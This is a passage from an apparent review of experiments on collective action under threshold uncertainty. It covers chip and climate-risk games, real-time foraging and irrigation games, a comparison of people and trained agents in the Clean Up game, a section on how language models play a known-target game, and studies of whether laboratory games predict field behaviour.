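When the target is uncertain, each extra chip between 100 and 200 lowers the chance of loss by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player. Each chip also pays every player 5 cents, so a €1 chip returns 20 cents to its buyer and €2 to the whole group. The group does best to give all 200 chips, but no selfish player would buy a €1 chip. If everyone stops at ten cheap chips, the total is 100, where the protection begins. Up to that point a 10-cent chip returns only 5 cents to its buyer, so selfish players buy none.

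| Condition | Average proposal | Pledges, added up | Chips given | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything known | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Damage uncertain | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Target uncertain | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When the target was uncertain, groups aimed higher and pledged slightly more than when it was known, but gave about half as much. In that condition, 82% of players gave less than they had pledged, compared with 2% when everything was known. The most common contribution was ten chips. Many people therefore gave more than a selfish player would, but almost no group gave enough to get any protection. Both failures with a known target happened because one player gave far less than they had pledged.

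The average loss was €15 and the average target was 150 in all four conditions, so a payoff table built from those averages would be the same for each. It would miss the difference between almost certain success and almost certain failure.

### How narrow the range must be

If an uncertain target removes the incentive to contribute, a narrow enough range should restore it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, worked out how narrow. Suppose a group is on course to reach the top of the range, and one player considers leaving out one expensive chip. This saves 95 cents, which is €1 minus the 5 cents the chip would have paid back. If the range is w chips wide, it also raises the chance of losing €15 by 1/w. Buying the chip is worthwhile if

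15/w ≥ 0.95,

so the range must be at most 15.8 chips wide. They compared five ranges, all centred on 150, with ten groups of ten for each.

| Target | Width | Groups that avoided the loss for certain | Players who gave at least their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

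With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that did not reach the top still had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. With a range ten chips wider, no group escaped it. These results fit the predicted dividing line, but the actual line could be at any width between 10 and 20 chips, since the experiment did not test widths in between.

The share of players who kept their pledges fell more gradually than the share of groups that succeeded. The break in group success is sharp partly because, under the rules, a group that ends just below the range is as certain to lose as one that gave nothing. The results for the narrowest and widest ranges exactly match those from 2012, so they probably come from the same groups, which would leave three new conditions.

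The formula also implies that the tolerable range grows with the damage. If the loss were €100 instead of €15, the widest tolerable range would be about 105 chips, so players would still have a reason to contribute with a range of 100 to 200. Where the range is too wide, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the game. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, did this by restricting trade with countries that did not join.

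### Unknown odds and early gifts

All these players knew that each target in the range was equally likely. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014), in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, also tested a target with unknown odds. Groups of six played for ten rounds with €40 each and could give €0, €2 or €4 a round. If they missed the target, they lost 90% of what they had left. Before rounds 1 and 6, players could propose a group total that bound nobody. The 180 students played one of three versions:

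- **Certainty:** the target was €120.
- **Risk:** the target was one of 13 amounts from €0 to €240, all equally likely.
- **Ambiguity:** the target was one of the same 13 amounts, but nobody knew the odds. One student went to another room and divided 52 balls among the amounts in any way they liked, without knowing why. A ball drawn after the game set the target.

In the risk version, the group does best by giving €100. Giving more would make success more likely but leave less money to protect. A group that gives €100 has €140 left and a 6/13 chance of keeping it all, so it ends with about €72 on average, compared with about €41 for a group that gives nothing. Selfish, risk-neutral players would give at most €40 between them.

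| Version | Average total | Lowest and highest total | Groups that gave at least €100 | Groups that gave at least €120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | €121 | €120 to €126 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Risk | €101 | €58 to €122 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Ambiguity | €83 | €26 to €118 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Every group met the known target, whereas half the groups failed in Milinski's experiment, where they could not make proposals. Under risk, groups gave almost exactly what was best for the group and far more than selfish players would. The further drop under ambiguity is less certain. It was not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for each group's first proposals and first-round contributions, although ambiguity may have its effect partly through them.

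When the target was uncertain, groups' first-round contributions predicted their later ones well, with a correlation of 0.72 under risk and 0.78 under ambiguity. Their opening proposals predicted later contributions less well, with correlations of 0.58 and 0.24. The group that gave the least overall (€26) gave €6 in the first round, and the group that gave the most under ambiguity (€118) gave €14. Early contributions may persuade others in a way that proposals can't, because they cost money. But groups with more generous members would give more both early and late, even if nobody paid attention to the first round.

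Players' accounts suggest that they paid attention to what others gave. Asked afterwards whether fairness had affected their contributions, 40% under ambiguity said they had given less than planned because others gave little, compared with 25% under risk and 3% under certainty. A payoff table with one simultaneous choice cannot represent this kind of reaction.

### A warning halfway through

If a narrow range restores cooperation, scientists might help by detecting early signs of a collapse. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, however, players knew the range from the start, while a real warning would reach people who had already spent years without one. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) gave 240 people $40 each and had them play the ten-round game in groups of six. In one condition the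 target was $120. In the other three, players first learned that it could be any amount from $0 to $240. Before round 6, some of these groups unexpectedly learned that the range was narrower.

| Condition | Average total | Groups that gave at least $120 | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target of $120 known | $119 | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 3 of 10 | 42% |
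| Warning: $84 to $156 | $109 | 4 of 10 | 38% |
| Warning: $108 to $132 | $124 | 7 of 10 | 61% |

Groups that received the narrow warning gave significantly more in the second half of the game than groups without a warning. They were also more likely to avoid the loss, but this difference was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with ten groups in each condition. The wide warning had little effect.

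The last column understates how strongly people responded, because a warning also rules out the lowest targets. A group that has given $101 has a 42% chance of being safe if the target could be anything from $0 to $240. That chance falls to 24% if the range is $84 to $156, and to zero if it is $108 to $132. After the narrow warning, groups had to give more just to keep the chance of being safe that they thought they had before it.

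Only two of the ten groups with the narrow warning gave the $132 needed to be completely safe. Hurlstone and colleagues find this worrying, since that was only $22 per player. But selfish players have a reason to stop earlier. At $132 each player has $18 left, and keeping another $1 raises the chance of losing 90% of that money by 1/24. The player keeps $1 but loses only about 68 cents on average, while the group as a whole loses about $4. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate an equilibrium total of about $125, close to the $124 that groups gave.

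They also note that uncertainty did much less harm here than in Barrett and Dannenberg's one-shot game, where groups facing the widest range had almost no chance of success. They suggest that repeated rounds may help, but the ranges may explain much of the difference. In both experiments, groups facing the widest range gave about two fifths of the maximum. That gave them a 42% chance of success when the range started at zero, and no chance when it started at 100 chips out of a possible 200.

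### Uncertainty that did less harm

Some people have kept cooperating when they faced a threshold. In *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty* (2020), Rocha, Schill and colleagues ran a game with 256 Colombian fishers in which the resource changed over time. On average, the fishers cooperated, meaning they maximised their own earnings while preserving the group's future opportunities. Cooperation in this sense is easier than in the chip game because a fisher who leaves fish in the water may catch some later, whereas a selfish player would never buy an expensive chip. The players and the game both differed from the earlier experiments, so it is hard to tell which explains the result.

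Not knowing the deadline also did less harm than not knowing the target. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020), in *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*, put 246 participants in groups of six. They used Milinski's rules, including the target of 120 and the 0.9 loss probability, but varied when the game ended. In one condition it always ended after round 10. In another it could end from round 8 on, with a one-third chance each round, and in the third from round 6 on, with a one-fifth chance. The average length was ten rounds in all three conditions, and every group knew this.

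With a fixed deadline, more than 65% of groups succeeded, typically reaching the target only in the last round. When the game could end from round 8, groups succeeded about as often and had usually reached the target by then. When it could end from round 6, groups also gave early, but fewer succeeded. The successful groups reached the target in round 8 on average, by which point 36% of games would already have ended.

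An unknown deadline is easier to handle than an unknown target, which a group can only be sure of meeting by giving more in total. With an unknown deadline, the group can pay the same 120 before the earliest possible end, which takes 15 a round if the game may stop after round 8. But paying early leaves less time to see whether the others will pay too.

Players in successful groups dealt with an uncertain deadline by responding to each other, giving more after rounds in which the others had given more. This pattern did not appear when the deadline was fixed. Contributions also became more unequal under uncertainty, with fewer players giving exactly 20 and more giving well above or below it. A simulation in the same study, in which players copied successful strategies, produced similar changes. Always giving 2 a round was stable only when the deadline was known.

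### Paying to find out

So far, information about the danger point has been free, but research costs money. In their 2026 model, Fernández Domingos and colleagues let each player pay to learn the target before deciding whether to contribute. In the six-player example, suppose three others are going to contribute and the target is equally likely to be any number of contributions from one to six. An informed player contributes only if the target is four. This has a one-in-six chance of happening and gains the player 0.4 of the endowment, so the information is worth about 0.067 of the endowment, or two thirds of the cost of a contribution. Fernández Domingos and colleagues prove that the information can never be worth more than a contribution costs.

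In a simulated population of 100, players formed groups of eight and copied successful strategies. When information cost a tenth as much as a contribution, groups met their targets more often at almost every level of risk. Players' payoffs improved much less, so avoiding more disasters cost them about as much as it saved. When information cost as much as a contribution, groups met their targets less often than when nobody could buy it.

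When one player's purchase informed the whole group, cooperation started at lower risk, but buying information then became a public good too. At low risk, buyers earned less than players who waited for someone else to buy. At higher risk they earned more, because the players who waited did not contribute if nobody in their group had bought the information.

When players on a network passed information to their neighbours, fewer people bought it but groups succeeded more often. Honest errors in passing it on did little harm, but false messages saying that no contributions were needed did much more. These messages were up to three times as damaging when they came from the best-connected players. Success recovered after the researchers removed the sources of the false messages.

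These results come from a simulation, but the paper also cites a 2025 experiment by Xu and Stangenberg in which people could pay to learn an uncertain target. Groups succeeded more often when they had this option, and even more often when players could see who had bought the information.

Players may also be unsure how likely a disaster is. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty*, simulated groups of six that needed three members to contribute a tenth of their endowment to avoid the risk of loss. The probability of loss could be anything from 0 to 1. Some players always contributed, some never did, and adaptive players paid to learn the probability and contributed only if it was above their personal limit.

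Adaptive players did best when information cost little and their limit was about 0.5. With a limit of 0.2, they contributed in 80% of games, and populations that included them cooperated more than populations without them. With a limit of 0.6 or 0.8, populations that included them cooperated less. At these higher limits, raising the cost of information increased cooperation because it drove out players who mostly used the information as a reason not to contribute.

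A player who is certain to be decisive gains by contributing whenever the probability of loss is above 0.1. An adaptive player who contributes only when that probability is above 0.6 therefore misses many chances to gain. Accurate information about the danger doesn't help much if people use the wrong threshold for contributing.

### Language models and a known target

The language models that kept contributing at zero risk were playing with a known target of 120. Their failures are a useful comparison for groups that face an unknown target. The table shows how groups of six copies of the same model did across eleven loss probabilities from 0 to 1. The best possible average payoff was 25.5.

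| Model | Games in which the group met the target | Average payoff per player |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 5.0 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20 both met the target every time, but Grok 4.20 kept contributing after the group was safe and ended with very little. Qwen3-235B usually gave 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, which left its groups short. If each player had repeated its previous move, all of those groups would have succeeded.

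When different models played together, one late shortfall could make a group fail. Five copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always gives exactly 20, succeeded in only 11 of 30 games when Qwen3-235B was the sixth player. If Qwen3-235B gives 18, the total is 118, which falls short. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 usually gave slightly more than they needed, so they could make up for Qwen3-235B's shortfall. Barrett and Dannenberg's students were similarly vulnerable when they knew the target. If a group had planned to give little more than the minimum, one broken pledge was enough to make it fail.

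Huynh and colleagues did not test an unknown target. If the models kept giving 2 a round, a group would end with 120 regardless of what it knew about the target. In Hurlstone and colleagues' game, that total would have a 50% chance of reaching the target when it could be anything from $0 to $240, compared with 42% for people. After the narrow warning, the models' chance would still be 50%, while people who responded to the warning had a 61% chance. A test with a warning halfway through would show whether the models can use information about the danger point.

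## Do people behave differently in games played in real time and space?

In the threshold games, players entered a number and waited to see the group's total. A fishing crew, by contrast, has to decide where to go and when to start while watching other boats do the same. Experimenters can recreate some of this by having each participant steer a figure around a shared screen. As in turn-based games, groups deplete the resource when they cannot talk and do much better when they can. Fines work less well than in many turn-based games, but the reason may have little to do with time or space.

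### A field of tokens

Ostrom co-wrote *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen, Holahan and colleagues, 2010), in which groups of five shared a field of 29 by 29 squares. Each four-minute period began with 210 tokens on the field. Participants moved with the arrow keys and pressed the space bar to pick up tokens, each worth 2 cents.

New tokens grew faster near existing ones, so growth needed both tokens and empty squares. If tokens cover a share p of the field evenly, and an empty square's chance of filling is proportional to the share of its neighbours that hold tokens, then total growth is proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.19 at the starting density of one quarter and peaks at 0.25 when the field is half full. The best plan was to keep the field about half full for most of the period and then harvest everything at the end. A group that did this could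 collect about 665 tokens, while a group that raced to harvest would get only a few more than the original 210.

The 165 participants formed 33 groups, and each group played six periods. In three of the periods, players could neither talk nor fine each other. In the other three, they could send text messages before the period, fine each other during it, or do both. Half of the conditions began with the restricted periods, and the other half ended with them. A fine cost the player who imposed it one token and took two from the target.

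Groups that started without talk or fines emptied the field in about 90 seconds, and even faster in the second and third periods. Groups that could talk often agreed to leave the field alone for a set time to let it fill up. In the researchers' regression, groups collected about 92 more tokens in a period with talk than the baseline of about 298, and each further period of talk added about 17. Groups that had talked in the first three periods still collected about 121 more tokens than others after the messages stopped.

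A later continuous-time fishing experiment had a similar result, reported in *Communication Among Harvesters Leads to Sustainable Fishing Behaviour* (Owusu, Kulesz and Merico, 2021). Laboratory participants can usually communicate without giving anything up, but Janssen, Tyson and Lee point out in *The effect of constrained communication and limited information* that people who share a real resource have to spend time and effort to do so.

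### Why the fines failed

In the foraging field, letting people fine each other raised a group's harvest by about 4 tokens before subtracting the cost of the fines, an increase statistically indistinguishable from zero. Earlier experiments with fixed payoff tables often found that fines increased the gross harvest, although the cost of the fines could outweigh the gain.

Janssen and colleagues suggest that the players did not know what the fines meant. When everyone picks one number a round, a player who has just given nothing can guess why somebody fined them. In the field, a fine might be for how much a player took, where they took it, or how fast they moved. Players who were fined slowed down afterwards in periods with talk, but behaved no differently from other players in periods without it.

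Retaliation is another possible explanation. Players could return a fine immediately, and did so 13% of the time when they couldn't talk and 9% when they could. In a survey afterwards, participants who couldn't talk named fear of retaliation as an important reason for not fining. Turn-based public goods experiments that let people punish their punishers have also found little punishment and little cooperation. A small game with return fines might therefore have predicted the result without modeling real time or space.

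The 2010 experiment had no turn-based version to separate these explanations. The one-minute Prisoner's Dilemma, in which only the length of a round changed, is better evidence that timing itself matters.

### Learning from bad enforcement

In *Learning from regulatory failure*, DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues (2024) used a similar field to test whether groups can learn from fines that go wrong. Their 288 students played in groups of four, 72 groups in all. With good management, a group could collect about 548 tokens a round, but groups that raced typically collected about 232.

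During the first three rounds, players in some groups could fine each other but not talk, players in others could do neither, and the rest could do both. Every group had three rounds in which players could both talk and fine. The experimenters also gave half of the groups guidance based on Ostrom's work on how communities settle disputes, telling players to discuss whether, how and why to use fines, and to let both sides explain themselves after a fine.

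Before groups could talk, those with fines collected a median of about 210 tokens a round, the same as those without fines. The table shows the median harvest, after subtracting fines, in the rounds when groups could talk.

| What the group could do in the first three rounds | Talk without guidance | Talk with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Talk and fine | 346 | 374 |
| Neither | 362 | 395 |
| Fine only | 352 | 421 |

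Guidance helped most after the bad start with fines. In that condition, 7 of the 12 groups with guidance set up a system of fines, and 4 of them agreed to punish offenders jointly. Only 1 of the 13 groups without guidance set up a system. One player argued that an offender could not easily retaliate against three people at once, which suggests that retaliation was part of the problem.

The evidence for this pattern is modest because each figure in the table comes from 11 to 14 groups, and DeCaro and colleagues used one-sided tests. Groups that agreed on joint fines had the highest harvests, but they chose that system themselves and may have been better organised to begin with.

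### Players upstream and downstream

Everyone in the foraging field can reach the same tokens, but along a canal, upstream farmers take water first. In *Environmental variability and collective action*, Anderies, Janssen and colleagues (2012) gave five players fields in a row along a canal. In each round, the players could send messages for 40 seconds. Each player then had 10 tokens to keep or spend on maintaining the canal. The players then had 50 seconds to open and close their gates in real time.

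The canal started at 75% of full condition and lost 25 percentage points a round, and each token spent on it restored one point. At 45% or below it carried no water, and at 66% or above it could carry the river's whole flow of 30 cubic feet per second. A field that received 300 cubic feet of water earned its owner 15 tokens, 500 cubic feet earned 20, and anything under 150 earned nothing.

The river supplied 1,500 cubic feet in 50 seconds. If all five players took 300, they earned 15 each, or 75 in total. If each kept their gate open until their field had 500 cubic feet, the first two players earned 20 each, the third earned 19, and the last two earned nothing, for a total of 59.

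The downstream players could respond by refusing to pay for the canal. This was a weak threat in ordinary rounds, because the three upstream players had 30 tokens between them and needed only 25 to cover the wear. It was much stronger after a disaster. If a flood took the canal from 80% to zero, the group would need 46 tokens to get any water that round, and four players had only 40 between them.

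The 105 students played ten stable rounds. In the next ten, either canal damage or the water supply varied. The last two columns of the table below show the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the groups achieved. The scale is based on calculations by Anderies and colleagues and runs from 0% at the selfish equilibrium to 100% at the best possible result.

| What varied after round 10 | Group earnings per round, before | After | Share of possible gain, before | After |
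|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage, 15 to 35 points | 75.0 | 80.2 | 43% | 43% |
| Damage, 10 to 80 points | 77.2 | 70.7 | 49% | 17% |
| Water, 25 to 35 cubic feet per second | 77.2 | 73.9 | 49% | 41% |
| Water, 20 to 40 cubic feet per second | 79.1 | 69.9 | 54% | 31% |

Large variation reduced earnings significantly, while small variation did not. But each row is based on only five or six groups, and no group played the second ten rounds under stable conditions, so fatigue or built-up grievances could explain part of the change.

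Fairness seems to have mattered too. Groups that shared water unequally in the first ten rounds earned less in the next ten. The groups with the highest and lowest earnings in the later rounds both faced the same small changes in water supply. In the best group, players quickly settled on contributing five tokens each to the canal and made sure that the downstream players earned something. In the worst group, the last two players received almost no water, and one of them never contributed to the canal. The canal failed in round 14 and never recovered.

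A turn-based game could also put some players upstream, but real-time gates add the problem of carrying out a plan. A group whose members have agreed to take 300 cubic feet each still has to open and close five gates at the right moments.

### Cleaning a river while others watch

In the game Clean Up, apples stop growing unless someone leaves the orchard to clean a river. Software agents had played it for years before anyone published a test with people. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 120 students, recruited in London and put in 24 groups of five.

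Each group played 14 games of about two minutes. In seven of them, each player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much every player had recently cleaned. In the remaining seven, all the other players looked alike, and players saw only their own bar. Half the groups started with the identifiable games and half with the anonymous ones. Every two apples earned a point, worth half a penny.

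The researchers also trained 120 software agents for each condition and put them in groups of five. The table gives the averages. Turn-taking is 0 when one player makes every trip to the river and 1 when all five rotate. Territoriality is 0 when everyone cleans the same areas and 1 when no areas overlap.

| Average per game | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
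|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
| Group score | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| Turn-taking | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Territoriality | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

People cleaned more and scored more when others could identify them. Anonymous groups still cleaned 85% as much and scored 80% as much as identifiable groups, so Hughes and colleagues overstate the effect when they write that anonymity "destroys human cooperation" in this setting. The scores of people and agents are not comparable, because the agents played shorter games in which apples grew more slowly.

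To check that the game was a social dilemma for people, the researchers counted a player as cooperating if they cleaned for at least 76 steps, a cut-off they took from a natural break in the data. When all five players cooperated, each collected 372 apples on average. A single defector among four cooperators collected 466. When nobody cooperated, each player got 110, but a lone cooperator got 150.

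In payoff-table terms, this is greed without fear, as in Chicken. Even a selfish player who expects nobody else to clean does better by cleaning, so the group's main problem is deciding who does the work. Players chose how much to clean, so the lone cooperators in these averages may also have been better at collecting apples.

### What the agents' match with people shows

The agents earned reward for apples and lost some reward whenever their cleaning differed from the group's average. At each step, an agent received

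r = apple reward − α max(c̄ − c, 0) − β max(c − c̄, 0),

where c is a running total of the agent's own cleaning that loses 3% of its value per step, and c̄ is the group's average. On average α was about 2.7 and β about 0.18, so falling one unit behind the group cost an agent 15 times as much as being one unit ahead. Hughes and colleagues interpret this as a wish for a good reputation. In the anonymous condition, they added heavy noise to the agents' information about who had cleaned.

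The model reproduced both of the main human results. Its agents cleaned more when players were identifiable, and they preferred taking turns to dividing up the river. The first result follows almost directly from the model's design, because an agent that loses reward for cleaning less than the group average will clean more if it can see that average accurately. The agents also started with the assumption that cleaning is what counts, which Hughes and colleagues list as a limitation.

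Turn-taking is more informative because the reward includes nothing specifically for taking turns. Hughes and colleagues suggest that it is easier to learn than territories. A player in the orchard who sees the cleaner come back has a reliable signal to go to the river, because the apples soon start to thin out. An agent that moves at random is very unlikely to stay in one small area long enough to discover territories.

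The agents matched people less closely on turn-taking than on cleaning, though. People rotated only slightly more when they were identifiable, while agents rotated much more. In the researchers' analysis, turn-taking accounted for about 29% of the gain in people's scores and 47% of the gain in agents' scores.

Coordination and fines could also explain people's behaviour. The bars showed who had cleaned, but they also helped players coordinate by showing when the river needed attention. Players could give up 4 points to take 40 from someone else, and the bars showed whom to fine. In a questionnaire, participants reported more concern about what others thought of their cleaning in the identifiable games, averaging 4.0 on a seven-point scale compared with 1.8. This supports the reputation explanation but does not rule out the other two.

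A sharper test would hide one player's bar from the other four and tell that player it was hidden. If that player still cleaned as much as the others, a wish for reputation could not be the main cause.

The model is also a poor guide to how people came to cooperate. Each agent trained for 100 million steps. The students had only a few tutorials, and their scores did not change significantly between the first and last games in either condition, so they probably brought their habits from ordinary life. Hughes and colleagues claim only that their model is the first to reproduce the effects of both identifiability and anonymity, and they accept that other models might do so by a different mechanism. They argue that existing models with other motives would not react to anonymity, but they infer this from how those models work and did not test them against the human data.

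### The programme of *Beyond the Matrix*

Hertz, Koster, Janssen and Leibo (2024) make the wider case for experiments like these in *Beyond the Matrix*. They acknowledge that matrix games helped social psychology, where famous experiments of the 1950s and 1960s were expensive and hard to replicate because they used actors and elaborate sets. A payoff table can be reproduced exactly in any laboratory, and it gives a prediction that can be tested against people's behaviour.

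They mainly object that payoff tables leave out how people coordinate. In a shared space, a player can wait, gesture, follow someone, or stay in one area. Game theory focuses on players reasoning about each other's reasoning, but people often solve the problem by looking at the same landmark or watching where someone is heading. The tables also treat the situation as a small world in Savage's sense, where all the possible actions and outcomes are known in advance.

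Hertz and colleagues want researchers to vary features of both the environment and the players. Environmental features include where resources lie, how quickly they grow back, who can collect them, and whether players can talk. Player features include memory, field of view and motives. Researchers can set an artificial agent's motives directly, but they have to infer a person's from behaviour.

Some of these features are possible only in games with a spatial layout. Agents that could drive rivals away from a shared orchard learned to keep private patches. They harvested these patches more sustainably, but inequality increased. In a real-time experiment by Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues, half of the participants made a similar choice and paid to replace open access with private property.

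Other examples depend on delay. Hertz and colleagues describe a game in which one kind of berry is poisonous, but the effect comes so late that agents cannot work out which berry caused it. The agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry once the game marked anyone who had eaten it and rewarded others for punishing marked agents. Adding a rule against a harmless berry, which could only be a waste in a payoff table, helped them further because it gave them more practice at punishing and complying.

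Researchers plan to combine people and agents in a repeating cycle. They build an environment that both can play in, train agents there with different motives or abilities, test whether the agents' behaviour predicts people's, and adjust the agents where it doesn't. Later, agents trained to imitate recorded human play could help test policies before anyone tries them on real communities.

So far, there is little support for the full cycle. Hertz and colleagues' main example of a prediction checked against people is a 2021 preprint by Kevin McKee and colleagues, which reports the same Clean Up experiment that Hughes and colleagues published in 2025. Hertz and colleagues also note that no model with learning agents yet explains why talk helps people cooperate, although talk has the largest and most reliable effect in the foraging experiments.

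### What richer games cost

Experimenters often keep their games simple to exclude sources of noise. Janssen, Lee and Waring, who build richer games themselves, explain this choice in *Experimental platforms for behavioral experiments on social-ecological systems* (2014). They thought the field's main challenges were keeping complex experiments manageable and writing reliable software with little time and money, rather than adding complexity. They estimated that more than 1,000 papers had used z-Tree, a standard program for turn-based experiments, compared with about 10 for a framework from their own research centre that required skills in Java, networking and graphics.

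Real-time games also take more of each participant's time. A session of the 2024 foraging study lasted about two hours with four people per group, so each group took about eight hours of participants' time. The 2010 experiment had only five or six groups per condition, so an effect had to be large to show up. With five groups in each of two conditions, a standard rank test can reach the 1% significance level only if every group in one condition does better than every group in the other.

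Skill is a more serious problem because differences in skill can look like differences in motive. A player who cleans little in Clean Up may be selfish or may simply be bad at aiming. In the irrigation game, groups that scored better on a quiz about the rules earned no more during the stable rounds, but significantly more once conditions varied. One group's canal collapsed after its members agreed that not paying for it was the best strategy. They had answered 27% of the quiz questions correctly, compared with an average of 55% for groups in their condition. Their messages show that they had misunderstood the game, though their payments alone would have marked them as defectors.

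In *The importance of cognitive diversity for sustaining the commons*, Baggio, Freeman and colleagues (2019) had groups of four play a game in which they foraged for tokens, and tested the players' general reasoning and their ability to work out what other people are thinking. After the tokens began to grow more slowly, groups strong in both abilities were the least likely to exhaust the field, while groups strong in only one tended to exhaust it sooner. When growth improved instead, neither ability significantly predicted how long the tokens lasted. A collapse in a real-time game may therefore happen because people fail to understand the resource or each other, even when they all want to save it.

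Researchers could easily fix part of this problem by taking each player's harvest in a solo round into account when they compare players. That harvest measures skill, because a player alone on the field has no one to cooperate with or exploit. The 2024 study already included such a round, in which participants practised alone for four minutes before they joined a group.

Exact predictions, such as the threshold for cooperation in the repeated bay game, are harder to derive for games played in real time and space. Anderies and colleagues could calculate an equilibrium for the irrigation game only by assuming that players react instantly. For Clean Up, Hughes and colleagues instead estimated the payoffs from people's behaviour. A lone cleaner collected more apples than a player in a group where nobody cleaned, so some of the cleaning in the anonymous games may have been self-interested, but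 nobody can tell how much without an equilibrium to compare it with.

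## Do richer experiments predict behaviour outside the laboratory better?

Real-time games cost more to run than payoff tables, so it matters what researchers gain from them. A richer game may look more like a fishery, with boats, fish and a clock. People may also act in it more as they do at sea, and researchers may be able to use it to make better forecasts or give better advice. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because a game can closely resemble a fishery and still not help predict which crews will overfish. A simple payoff table might predict this well even though it looks less like a fishery.

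### What simple games predict

Some of the best evidence that simple games predict behaviour outside the laboratory comes from Ethiopia. Rustagi (2010), in *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, studied 49 groups that each used a shared forest. Members played a one-shot game that measured conditional cooperation, the tendency to give more when others give more. A survey measured how much they monitored the forest. Groups with more conditional cooperators managed their forests more successfully, partly by monitoring them.

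This is a demanding test, because the players were the forest's actual users and the outcome was the state of the trees. It doesn't show whether the cooperation or the good management came first, since people who share a well-run forest may learn to cooperate there. According to *The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management*, groups had the best forests only when they had both formal rules and cooperative values.

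Other results are less encouraging. *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) lists earlier studies that compared people's choices in games with their behaviour elsewhere. Seven found significant correlations, 14 had mixed results and five found none. The true correlation may be weaker than these studies suggest, because positive results are easier to publish.

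Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez then ran a broader test with 363 people, mostly current and former students in London. Participants played seven one-shot games, including a public goods game, and returned another day for an unrelated task. As they left, each faced one of five staged situations. An assistant asked for help carrying boxes, asked to borrow a phone, or collected money for a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory itself. Of those asked, 88% helped carry the boxes and 33% gave to the environmental charity.

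The researchers compared eight decisions from the games with behaviour in each situation and with all the donations pooled. Only one of the 48 correlations was significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. The individual situations were a weak test because each involved only 44 to 73 people, and with 50 people a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant. The pooled donations came from 180 people, so a correlation of about 0.15 would have been enough, but none of the decisions that everyone made correlated that strongly with donations. None of the five situations involved a shared stock, so the experiment is better evidence about generosity than about fishing.

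Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez combined the earlier studies in a meta-analysis. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that 39.7% of the correlations between laboratory and field behaviour were significant and that the average was 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the differences between people.

Part of the problem may be that a single act is a noisy measure of a person. Suppose one choice in a game and one act at sea each have a correlation of 0.4 with how cooperative a crew generally is. If nothing else connects them, their correlation with each other is only 0.16. Averaging over seven games and 14 acts raises it to about 0.64. In *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error* (2023), the same two researchers tracked people's helpful acts for 14 days and had them play three games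 on seven occasions. The games predicted behaviour much better when the researchers averaged over more acts and rounds. Such averages could help a harbour master identify generally cooperative crews, but would be less useful for predicting what one crew will do on one night.

### What climate experiments include

Martin, Timmons and Lunn (2026), in *How well do economic games model collective climate action?*, reviewed 165 studies, 158 of them experiments. The most common designs were collective-risk dilemmas (67 studies) and public goods games (61). The table shows how many studies included various features of the real climate problem.

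| Feature | Studies |
|---|---|
| Several rounds | 109 |
| Players can take from a common fund or resource | 47 |
| Unequal wealth or unequal damage | 41 |
| Harm is a side effect of players' own choices | 38 |
| Real effects on the climate, such as buying carbon credits | 35 |
| Participants from a group of interest, such as policymakers or affected communities | 21 |
| Players can communicate | 17 |
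| Some cooperation, trust or damage already exists at the start | 10 |

Researchers have added repetition far more often than anything else on the list. Players also nearly always cooperate by handing over money, while real climate action often means giving up a flight or putting in time and effort. One study in the review found that people contributed less when they had to give effort instead of money. People also act on climate change in different ways. City residents may drive less while farmers change how they use fertiliser, and neither group may notice what the other is doing.

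Real-time resource games have some of the missing features. In Clean Up, cooperating takes time, and in the foraging field the damage is a side effect of collecting tokens. But researchers have hardly tested which of the missing features affect behaviour. Martin and colleagues found no study that directly compared a neutral description of a game with one about climate change, and none that compared the same game with and without a real climate outcome. Two studies compared people's cooperation in games with their donations of carbon credits, and they suggest that the games may be poor predictors of behaviour outside the laboratory.

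Martin and colleagues advise policymakers to check whether a game has the same incentives and information as the problem they face. Collective-risk games suit treaty negotiations, while public goods games may suit a shared local energy scheme. On this view, a feature is worth adding to a game only if it matters to the policymaker's decision.

### Control against realism

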